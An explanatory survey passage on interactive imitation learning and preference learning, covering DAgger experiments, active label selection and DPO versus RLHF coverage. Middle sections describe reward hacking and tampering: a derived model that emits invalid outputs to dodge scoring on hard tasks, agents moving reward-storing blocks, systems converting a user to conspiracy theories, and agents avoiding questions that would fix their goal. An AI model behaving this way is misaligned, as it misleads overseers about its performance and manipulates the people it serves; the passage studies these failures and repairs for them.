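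Both tests can miss a mistake that the learner makes confidently. If all the policies learned the same wrong rule from the expert's data, their actions agree, and if the estimate of success contains the same error, the estimated risk is low.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a related failure in a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the expert saw a need to intervene, but the learner's uncertainty stayed too low to trigger a request. The learner's uncertainty did trigger a request on a curve it could already handle.

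Cai and colleagues' alternative predicts disagreement with the expert instead of uncertainty. The expert watches the first two episodes and steps in when necessary. A network then learns to give low values to the expert's actions and high values to actions that differ from them, and the car requests help when the value is high. With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, this learner succeeded in 82 percent of test drives, compared with 58 percent for ThriftyDAgger and 33 percent for behavior cloning. The experts were neural networks, and Cai and colleagues assume they behave correctly. The method also relies on the expert having corrected something similar before, so the car may not request help when it makes a new kind of mistake.

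*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls confident errors *unknown unknowns*, such as when an image classifier labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Active learning doesn't find them because it requests labels where the model is unsure. The paper's search method groups cases with similar features and confidence, requests labels in different groups, and then requests more where errors turn up. Confident cases therefore get labeled too, but this means checking many answers that were right.

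With chatbots, the learner can choose which prompts people label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) say in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting preferences often involves active learning. But Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) had found in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that most projects picked prompts at random, and they prove that this can leave a large error.

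In their example, every prompt has two possible answers, and a reward model scores answers by two features with true weights

$$\theta^*=\alpha\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

On all prompts but one, the better answer differs from the worse one by $(1,0)$. On the odd prompt it differs by $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. In both cases the better answer is worth $\alpha/2$ more. With 1,000 prompts, 50 random labels and the value of $\alpha$ used in the proof (about 13.8), there is a 90 percent chance that the learner never draws the odd prompt and that every label favors the better answer. The fitted model then puts all its weight on the first feature, so it assigns 99.9 percent probability to the wrong ranking of the odd prompt's answers.

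The active method that Das and colleagues propose would select the odd prompt for labeling despite that certainty. It measures how few labels bear on a feature, not how close a prediction is to 50 percent. This works because the features capture what is unusual about the prompt. If a white dog and a white cat had the same features, counting labels would not help. Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt. If they averaged over all 1,000 prompts instead, the error would count a thousandth as much.

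Experiments with language models have found smaller benefits from active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO, which trains a model directly on comparisons of its fresh answers, without a separate reward model. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, active selection did not consistently improve how often a judge preferred the trained model, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help the small Gemma-2B model in one setting where, under two of the judges, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with random selection but hardly at all with active selection. Das and colleagues also report gains for Gemma-2B and the older GPT-2.

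Oh and colleagues used other AI models as judges and tried only one selection rule. That rule first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers that the model scores most differently. Its first step tends to pass over prompts that the model answers confidently but wrongly. Win rates and benchmark averages would also barely change if the model got one prompt in a thousand wrong.

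### Drifting out of the data

A learner that never asks for anything can still end up with fewer labels on its failures. Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning on tasks that it attempts, and the pipeline discards invalid outputs, such as those in a format that the scoring program can't read. On a hard prompt, a valid attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. Success scores +1 and failure −1, so a valid attempt is worth

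$$v=0.3\times1+0.7\times(-1)=-0.4$$

on average. What follows is a derivation for an invented pipeline and not an account of any company's system, though the software company Cursor has reported a similar problem with its Composer model.

The basic policy-gradient method changes the model after each output $y$ in proportion to

$$(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y),$$

where $r$ is the score and the gradient is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The *baseline* $b$ is a reference score that developers subtract to reduce noise. Let $q$ be the probability of an invalid output, and let one parameter $w$ control it through $q=1/(1+e^{-w})$.

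1. With probability $q$ the output is invalid. The pipeline discards it, so $w$ does not change.
2. With probability $1-q$ the output is valid. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to $w$ is $-q$, and the average of $r-b$ is $v-b$.
3. The average change in $w$ is therefore proportional to
$$(1-q)(v-b)(-q)=q(1-q)(b-v).$$

Without a baseline, $b=0$ and the change is $0.4\,q(1-q)$, which is positive, so invalid outputs become more common. Discarding invalid outputs produces the same average change as keeping them and giving them a score of $b$, or 0 without a baseline. Either score can be better than −0.4.

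If 1 percent of outputs are invalid at the start, the step size is 1, and valid attempts keep succeeding 30 percent of the time, the invalid share reaches 50 percent after about 270 average updates and 90 percent after about 33 more. If the model improves until it succeeds more than half the time, $v$ becomes positive and the pull reverses. A model that never produces an invalid output has no pull, because $q=0$. The derivation doesn't assume that the model contains any information about the pipeline.

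The pull vanishes in expectation if $b$ is the average score of the retained attempts on the same prompt, because that average estimates $v$. With the average of the actual batch, it even cancels exactly. The log-probability of a valid output splits into two parts,

$$\log\pi(y)=\log P(\text{valid})+\log\pi(y\mid\text{valid}).$$

All retained attempts on a prompt share the first part. Its total effect is zero, because it is proportional to the sum of each attempt's score minus the average score of the retained attempts, and these differences always add up to zero.

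An average over different prompts doesn't have this property. If we add an equally common, easier prompt on which a valid attempt is worth 0.6, the average over both prompts is about 0.1 while invalid outputs are few. Training then makes invalid outputs more likely on the hard prompt, where $b-v$ is 0.5, and less likely on the easy prompt, where it is −0.5. As invalid outputs replace the hard attempts, the retained average rises toward 0.6 and $b-v$ on the hard prompt doubles toward 1. The model ends up avoiding being scored on the tasks it usually fails, and its average measured score rises from 0.1 to 0.6 without any improvement at either task.

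Scoring invalid outputs as failures also removes the problem. The average change becomes $q(1-q)(-1-v)$, or $-0.6\,q(1-q)$ on the hard prompt, whatever the baseline.

### Planning for easier labels

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) says that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. A change in how people label the agent's behavior can be such an event. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system may have an incentive without acting on it. To plan for better labels, the system also has to foresee how its actions will affect them.

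Whether a system changes its user's preferences can depend on how many steps ahead it optimizes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. The first one he sees scores −100. He then changes his mind, and each later one scores +100. A system that maximizes Bob's ratings over three or more steps will convert him, but one that looks only one step ahead will not.

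Some researchers, including Krueger and colleagues, therefore recommend training systems only on immediate consequences. This rules out influence that is rewarded only after many steps, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can encourage other kinds of influence. For example, clickbait gets a good rating at once, and a short-sighted objective doesn't count the later loss of trust.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) compared short and long horizons in a 3D game about collecting apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move. An agent trained on long-term reward tampered with the blocks in 78 percent of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. An agent that could not alter its reward earned 14.8 and disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes.

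Agents that maximized only the approval of their current action tampered in 18 or 26 percent of episodes, depending on the algorithm. They moved blocks they came across on the way to apples but didn't go looking for blocks. The difference between these agents and the long-term agent shows that the horizon matters, but not that the long-term agent planned, since trial and error over long episodes could produce the same behavior. A model that could predict the effects of its own training might also deliberately act to limit how training changes it.

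### Learning a goal by asking about it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what their goal is while pursuing it. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as the goal. A child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, and a child who wants to be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for becoming one.

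A history $h$ is the complete record of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ assigns each history a probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ for every candidate reward function $R$. The expected reward function after $h$ is

$$e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R.$$

Let $\xi$ be the agent's prior beliefs about its environment $\mu$, which here consists of what each parent would say. Three terms describe the process:

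- It is *unriggable* if the average of $e_\rho(h)$ over the histories that a policy produces is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far.
- It is *riggable* otherwise, which means that the agent can push the expected outcome in some direction.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if some rule $\eta$ links reward functions to environments so that
$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$
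The agent's actions can then reveal the right reward function but can't determine it.

If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, each career has a 50 percent chance whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child can still influence it, because the choice of parent determines the career whenever the parents would disagree.

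Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if its color wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. White and Black remain equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. The agent will reverse the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

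Rigging can also make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother, who will say "banker", lowers the reward by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. For every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabeled, without changing the structure of the process, so that the best policy does accept one.

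Their repair is to learn from what would have happened under a fixed default policy $\pi$. The new process uses the rule

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho).$$

Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written down and put in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

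They tested the repair in a small grid world with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. The agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, and her answer counted as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Value by its own reckoning | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the repaired agent |
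|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids the question that would settle its goal. If it doesn't ask, it counts the money at half value, which is still 5. This resembles the chat assistant that changes the subject when a user mentions its mistakes. Q-learning builds no model of how the parents behave, so trial and error was enough to produce the avoidance. The comparison favors the repaired agent, though, because the default policy asks the same parent whose answer defines success.

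### Labels that depend on what the learner did

The fix is much harder to use with real people. Everitt and colleagues note that the fix requires a safe default policy and a labeling mechanism that the agent can learn and that works the same way in the actual and the hypothetical world. They also warn that the agent may ignore a real update if people would not have made it under the default policy.

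Corrections of a learner's mistakes are updates of this kind. Suppose the default policy is for a human to drive, so the car never reaches the edge of the road. If the learner drifts there and an expert corrects it, that correction would not have existed under the default. A strict version of the repair could therefore discard the labels that make on-policy training useful.

We can avoid this by holding the expert's answers fixed instead of the states. If the expert would give the same advice at the edge however the car got there, a correction reveals a fact about the expert. If a learner treats corrections only as evidence of such facts, its learning process is uninfluenceable. DAgger's theory makes the same assumption about the expert, but the assumption doesn't rule out the policy that drives off the cliff, since all the corrections that policy receives are accurate.

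Human answers often depend on what the learner did. A rater who has just read a confident but wrong explanation may believe it. The repair would need the answer this rater would have given without reading the explanation, which nobody recorded. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so developers would have to decide a lot in advance. A developer could approximate the repair by collecting some labels from people with no contact with the learner, but would then have to extrapolate from those labels to the learner's new behavior.

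Carroll and colleagues examine a similar objective, which judges a system by the preferences people would have developed without it. Under this objective, the system forgoes help that would improve people's preferences, and it can still be rewarded for unwanted influence. In one of their examples, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. He would want to be a poet even without the system's influence, so the system pushes him to become one.

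The method of Uesato and colleagues, *decoupled approval*, is a more practical partial repair. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest approval and $c$ the distortion that $a$ causes in the feedback. Because $c$ doesn't depend on $k$, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k)+c)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]=\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)].$$

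The last factor is always zero because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the distortion disappears. In the apple game, tampering fell from 18 to 6 percent of episodes with one algorithm, matching the agent whose reward was out of reach. It fell from 26 to 12 percent with the other algorithm.

The approval in that experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards, whereas a person would have to judge the long-term effects of an action that nobody has carried out. The proof also assumes that the distortion shifts the ratings of all actions equally. That may be roughly true when flattery has put the rater in a good mood, but not when an argument has convinced the rater, because the argument raises the rating of the answer it supports.

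## Experiments with games, driving and robots

In the first tests of DAgger, corrections worked better than demonstrations on all three tasks. When people corrected real robots, the results depended heavily on how they gave the corrections, and in one study ordinary demonstrations worked better than corrections.

### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues began with Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off at any point. A person steered with a joystick, and a linear controller learned to predict the joystick's position from the colors in the game image. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. Extra laps by the expert did not help the behavior clone, because most were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.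 With SMILe, an earlier method that also labels the learner's states, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. SMILe's final policy picks at random among policies from different rounds, and some are bad.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The Mario trained by cloning the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a good distance away and its demonstrations never showed Mario standing right next to one. DAgger's Mario got stuck too, but it received labels there and learned to get out. With 5,000 labels per round for 20 rounds, it covered about 3,000 units in stages that averaged about 4,250 units long.

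Letting the expert act part of the time after the first round helped slightly. Mario covered 3,030 units when the expert's share of the steps halved every round, and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, Mario spent much of the early rounds stuck in one place, which produced many labels for the same situation. But learning was much slower when the expert's share shrank by only 10 percent per round.

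The third test was handwriting recognition on about 6,600 words. The program read each word from left to right and used its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. It got 82 percent of letters right without using the previous letter, 83.6 percent when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5 percent with DAgger. The gain is small compared with the games, probably because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, which still includes the image of the next letter.

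All three learners were linear, so the Mario learner had little chance of copying a planner that can simulate the game. The experiments don't show whether corrections would still do better with a learner that could represent the expert's policy.

### People correcting a robot

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested this in 100 random grid worlds, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares. With a linear learner, corrections beat demonstrations, though neither matched the expert. With deep decision trees, which could represent the expert, both methods matched the expert after the same amount of data. This fits the later theorem by Foster and colleagues that interaction has no general advantage for such learners. Making 30 percent of the labels random slowed both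 methods about equally. The noise affected only the labels, not the expert's path, so it could not ruin the rest of a demonstration the way it did in the work of Sriraman and colleagues.

Corrections did worse than demonstrations in a simulation where a point mass had to reach a target and became four times heavier in one region. The demonstrations stayed out of that region, and a linear learner trained on them matched the expert. DAgger's policies entered the region, so the learner had to fit one linear rule to two different ones, and it never matched the expert.

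Laskey and colleagues also prove that DAgger can settle permanently on the worse of two policies even if every label is correct. In their example, an episode has three steps, and the learner must either always go left or always go right. The expert goes left at the first fork, then left again on the left branch but right on the right branch. One in four attempts to go left at the first fork slips to the right.

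1. "Always left" disagrees with the expert on 0.5 steps per episode on average, and "always right" on one step, so "always left" is better.
2. Suppose DAgger starts from a single demonstration, and the expert happens to slip. The labels are then left, right, right.
3. The learner picks the policy that matches most labels, which is "always right".
4. Every later episode goes down the right branch and adds the labels left, right, right, so "right" keeps its majority.

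The chance of this start is 25 percent with one demonstration and about 0.04 percent with ten. With enough demonstrations, cloning is certain to learn "always left". The greedy learner in the earlier example never found out that option B was better. Here, the expert advises going left at the fork in every episode, but the two later labels outweigh that advice.

The study also had ten students at UC Berkeley teach a physical robot arm to push one of four clustered objects until it was at least 10 cm from the others. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Training then continued in two ways, one with 40 more demonstrations and the other with 40 episodes in which the robot acted and the student corrected it. To give corrections, students watched the robot's attempt on video at half speed and used a mouse to show what it should have done. With 60 episodes each, deep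 neural networks trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60 percent of tests, while those trained partly on corrections succeeded in about 40 percent.

Laskey and colleagues looked for two causes. First, the robot's mistakes put it in places where the right action was more complicated, such as backing up or changing direction quickly. When each policy was tested on held-out episodes of the kind of data it was trained on, the corrected policies had an average error of 3.4 mm, compared with 2.1 mm for the other policies. Second, the students did not label consistently. Five of them gave new demonstrations and then tried to reproduce the same movements with the mouse. The correlation between the demonstrated and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm.

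The 20-point gap therefore reflects both harder states and a poor labeling method. The study doesn't separate the two effects, and an interface that let people act more naturally might have reversed the result.

### Praise that depends on the learner's past

Even a person with a good interface may judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. After each step, the workers moved a slider between −50 and 50, whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

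The dog's behavior was fixed in advance. In the first two episodes, some workers saw a "bad" dog that walked through the green squares, some an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some a "good" dog that took the shortest allowed path. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. All workers were therefore judging the same action in the same place at the first step of that episode, so their ratings of it show whether the dog's earlier behavior affects the rating.

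| Behavior in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The workers rewarded the detour as an improvement on bad behavior and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such a rating estimates the action's *advantage*,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ and then following the learner's current policy, and $V^\pi$ is the expected reward from following that policy throughout. Suppose three actions lead to rewards of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 for a learner that nearly always picks the worst action, and about −5 for one that nearly always picks the best.

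COACH treats each human rating as an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behavior. One of its developers used it to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviors, each in under two minutes. An older method, TAMER, treats ratings as fixed scores for actions. TAMER learned the three simple behaviors but failed to learn the two that combined simpler ones. In one test, it learned to stay still near a ball after many rapid rewards, but a single further reward for staying lowered its estimate for that action, and the robot drove away.

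This is a problem for methods that keep data from every round. An action label such as "turn left" can stay correct for years, but a rating of "good" may only have meant "better than last time", so a learner that starts out badly can be praised for mediocre behavior. A trainer who keeps rating will probably stop praising it, since workers who had already seen two detours punished the third. However, the old ratings stay in the data and still favor the detour.

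### Labels only when a person takes over

The constant switching of control in DAgger also affects the labels. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that it feels like a delay in the controls, and that people respond by overcorrecting. Their *human-gated* version works as follows:

1. The learner drives while a person watches.
2. When the person judges the situation unsafe, they take full control and drive back to safety.
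3. The system records the person's actions during the takeover and nothing else.
4. The person hands control back, and the learner later retrains on the takeovers and the original demonstrations.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and cloning on a two-lane road with parked cars in the way. All three methods started from the same 10,000 demonstrated actions and then received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds, so cloning is a proper control with fixed demonstrations. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned fastest, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the person had less control. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the clone left the road six times and collided once, DAgger left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that these tests were too few for firm conclusions.

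According to *RoG-DAgger* (2026), takeover data in driving mainly teach recovery because the moments before the takeover have no labels. If a car drifts toward the edge of the road for three seconds before its driver takes over, the new labels show only how to get back, so the next version may drift the same way and then recover. The paper's method also gives the model a target path and speed for the moments before the takeover. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) notes that ordinary HG-DAgger also doesn't use the rejected action as a negative example.

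As in the takeover logs from Chinese cities, stretches where nobody intervened have no labels, whether the person approved of the driving, missed a problem or was too slow to react. Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognize danger and respond to it. In their last round, HG-DAgger collected fewer labels because the car stayed out of trouble, but labels would also have become scarce if the car had merely stopped alarming the driver.

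### Recent comparisons with fixed demonstrations

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changed what people do when they take over from the robot. The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes the current step of the task, and the episode ends there. An expert trying to finish quickly would not move back, because doing so undoes some progress, but it requires less precision than finishing from an awkward position and teaches the robot to try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the robot can always reset, three attempts give it an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Ordinary demonstrations rarely show recoveries. In a sample from DROID, a widely used robot data set, only 3.68 percent of episodes contained one.

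A two-armed robot trained this way hung up a shirt in 78.3 percent of 60 trials after 5 hours of data. An earlier system had reached 75 percent on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. Hu and colleagues also trained policies on demonstrations alone, using the same amount of human-collected data. Their method needed at most half as much data to reach the same performance, and HG-DAgger fell in between. The comparison slightly favors the interactive methods, because their training data also included the robot's own complete successes, which didn't count as human-collected data.

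In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), corrections also quickly improved a robot at folding a box and hanging a jacket. Average progress through the tasks rose from 6.82 percent with demonstrations alone to 50.68 percent after one round of corrections and 79.77 percent after two. Training only on the takeovers, as HG-DAgger does, reached 69.77 percent, so the rest of each episode was useful too. These figures don't show how much the robot would have improved with the same amount of extra demonstrations.

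In *HIL-UMI* (2026), a person performs the task with a handheld device while the robot stays still. The system compares the person's actions with what the policy would do and collects data where the two differ strongly. This method beat HG-DAgger at clearing a table, and collecting data was 5.63 times as fast. The person produces the states, but the learner's weaknesses determine which ones enter the data. Some of the benefit of corrections may therefore come from choosing the right states to label, whether the learner or a person reaches them.

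In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) compared further cloning with two methods that use a driving model's own drives, testing in 441 simulated scenes reconstructed from real driving logs. In RoaD, the model drives, and training favors whichever of its planned paths is closest to the human log. In OPTED, a teacher trained by reinforcement learning labels the states the model reaches.

| Model | Training | Scene score (%) | At-fault collisions (%) |
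|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | None beyond the original | 26.5 | 10.2 |
| TransFuser | More cloning | 12.8 | 26.0 |
| TransFuser | RoaD | 32.9 | 17.1 |
| TransFuser | OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4 |
| VaVAM | None beyond the original | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| VaVAM | More cloning | 25.2 | 12.8 |
| VaVAM | RoaD | 30.7 | 11.0 |
| VaVAM | OPTED | 37.1 | 13.5 |

OPTED had the highest score for both models, but its teacher's labels differ from those in a human log, so the states alone don't explain its gain over cloning. RoaD also scored higher than cloning, and that comparison is cleaner because both rely on human driving. TransFuser's overall score rose by more than half after OPTED, but it caused more than twice as many collisions as before.

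### Braking for the brake light

Most of these gains are in recovering from mistakes. Corrections can also change which features the learner responds to, which is closer to a change in values. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A learner trained to copy the driver, if it sees the dashboard, can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian ahead. It does well on the demonstrations but badly on the road, where the light stays off until something else makes the car brake.

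"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" shows that extra input can help a learner predict an expert's actions but make it perform worse. The paper reproduces this problem in five control tasks and games by adding the previous action to the learner's input. In Pong, the previous action appeared as a number on the screen. The learner that saw the number predicted held-out expert actions better than the one that didn't, but scored lower when it played. The paper also cites a driving simulator experiment in which adding the car's past positions improved predictions of the expert's actions. With this history, the car drove 145 units of distance and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 269 units and 1.3 interventions without it.

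A learner can't tell from the demonstrations alone that the previous action is the wrong cue. In MountainCar, a task about driving up a steep hill, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two inputs the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Choosing inputs by how well they predict the expert would therefore rank the wrong cue above one of the right ones.

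A label in the learner's own state can expose the mistake. The car approaches a pedestrian with its light off and doesn't slow down, and the expert says "brake". A rule based on the light can't explain this label. DAgger will collect such labels eventually, but de Haan and colleagues look for them deliberately:

1. Train one network to imitate the expert while randomly hiding some of its inputs, so that it learns a policy for every subset of inputs.
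2. Run a mixture of these policies, and find the states where they disagree most.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those states.
4. Keep the subset of inputs whose policy best matches the answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this method beat DAgger with the same number of questions. To reach a similar reward, DAgger needed hundreds of questions in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Expert questions didn't work in the Atari games, but a version that ran the policies and compared their total rewards worked.

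Fixed demonstrations can be enough if there is already some information about which cues the learner should use or ignore. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading cue is the previous action and adjusts for it without running the learner during training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human expert was looking. Corrections are most useful when nobody knows in advance which cue the learner will pick up.

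As with Pomerleau's van on its return trip, the wrong rule here leads to visibly bad driving. A wrong reward function could be worse because a robot might pursue it competently. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study in which robots learned reward functions for three tasks from people's comparisons of the robots' behavior. The robots picked up wrong cues even with large numbers of comparisons, however the comparisons were collected.

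To find a difference in values, we would need a cue that neither training method had tested. Suppose a cloned driver and a corrected driver have the same expert, drive equally well, and met pedestrians only on crosswalks during training. Both may have learned to brake for pedestrians, or both for occupied crosswalks. Testing them with a pedestrian elsewhere on the road would show whether corrections on other matters had made the right rule more likely. None of the experiments above includes such a test. They measure performance on the same track, in new levels of the same game, or with the same kinds of objects in new positions, where better recovery is enough to explain a higher score.

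## Preference labels on fresh and on stored answers

People who correct a robot respond to something it has just done. With language models, the labels can be for answers that an older model wrote. Suppose a company has 50,000 human comparisons of answers from last year's model, and this year's model writes different ones. The company can fit a reward model to the old comparisons and use it to score the new answers, or it can pay people to compare the new answers. Researchers call both approaches "online", but only the second adds human judgments of the new model's answers.

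### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF for language models usually aims for answers with a high reward $R$ that stay close to a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the SFT model. For a prompt $x$, the policy should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second average is the KL divergence from the reference policy. It grows when the current policy assigns high probability to answers that the reference policy rarely produces, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the earlier uses of this letter) sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Both averages are over the current policy's answers, so estimating them requires fresh answers.

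Standard RLHF fits $R$ to stored comparisons and then trains the policy on fresh answers that $R$ scores. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy for any reward has a known form,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for $R$ gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so we can put the policy straight into the Bradley-Terry model. If people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is

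$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This loss needs only the stored pairs, so the model never has to write anything during training.

| Method | Answers the policy trains on | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed data set | Stored | People, once |
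| RLHF with one round of comparisons | Fresh | A reward model fitted to the stored human labels |
| Online DPO | Fresh | A reward model, an AI judge or people |
| Iterated RLHF | Fresh | A reward model that developers refit each round to new labels on recent answers |

### An answer that the data never contain

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but the data may contain no information about some answers. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyze this problem through *coverage*, which measures how well a data set represents the answers that a given policy would produce.

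Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy writes A and B 49.95 percent of the time each and C 0.1 percent of the time. The stored comparisons contain only A and B, and people chose A in three out of four. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy writes A three times as often as B. Many policies do that:

| A | B | C | DPO loss per comparison | KL divergence |
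|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.562 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.562 | 3.52 |
| 3% | 1% | 96% | 0.562 | 6.47 |

The loss would be the same in all three rows even if C were an insult or a made-up fact. DPO's formula was derived from an objective that penalizes drift, but on stored pairs the penalty applies only to A and B.

RLHF calculates the penalty on the policy's own answers, so the penalty applies whenever the policy writes C. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.1 and B at 0, which fits the comparisons, but wrongly scores C at 2. With the penalty, the best policy for these scores still writes C only 0.4 percent of the time.

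Song and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the rewards on the reference policy's answers. DPO's shortfall is at most of order

$$C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is the largest factor by which any policy could write an answer more often than the reference policy does. In the example it is 1,000, from a policy that always writes C. If the reference policy never writes C at all, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is infinite, and some policies that fit A and B almost perfectly are infinitely bad by the original objective. For RLHF the same bound holds with a smaller factor, which counts only policies whose KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ is the largest score the reward model can give.

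How much this helps depends on $\beta$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard implementations set it between 0.01 and 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$ and the same scores as before, the best policy writes C 94 percent of the time. The limit on KL divergence is then 40, while a policy that writes only C reaches just 6.9, so the limit rules nothing out. Sampling fresh answers penalizes the policy for drifting toward C, but someone has to label C to show that it is bad.

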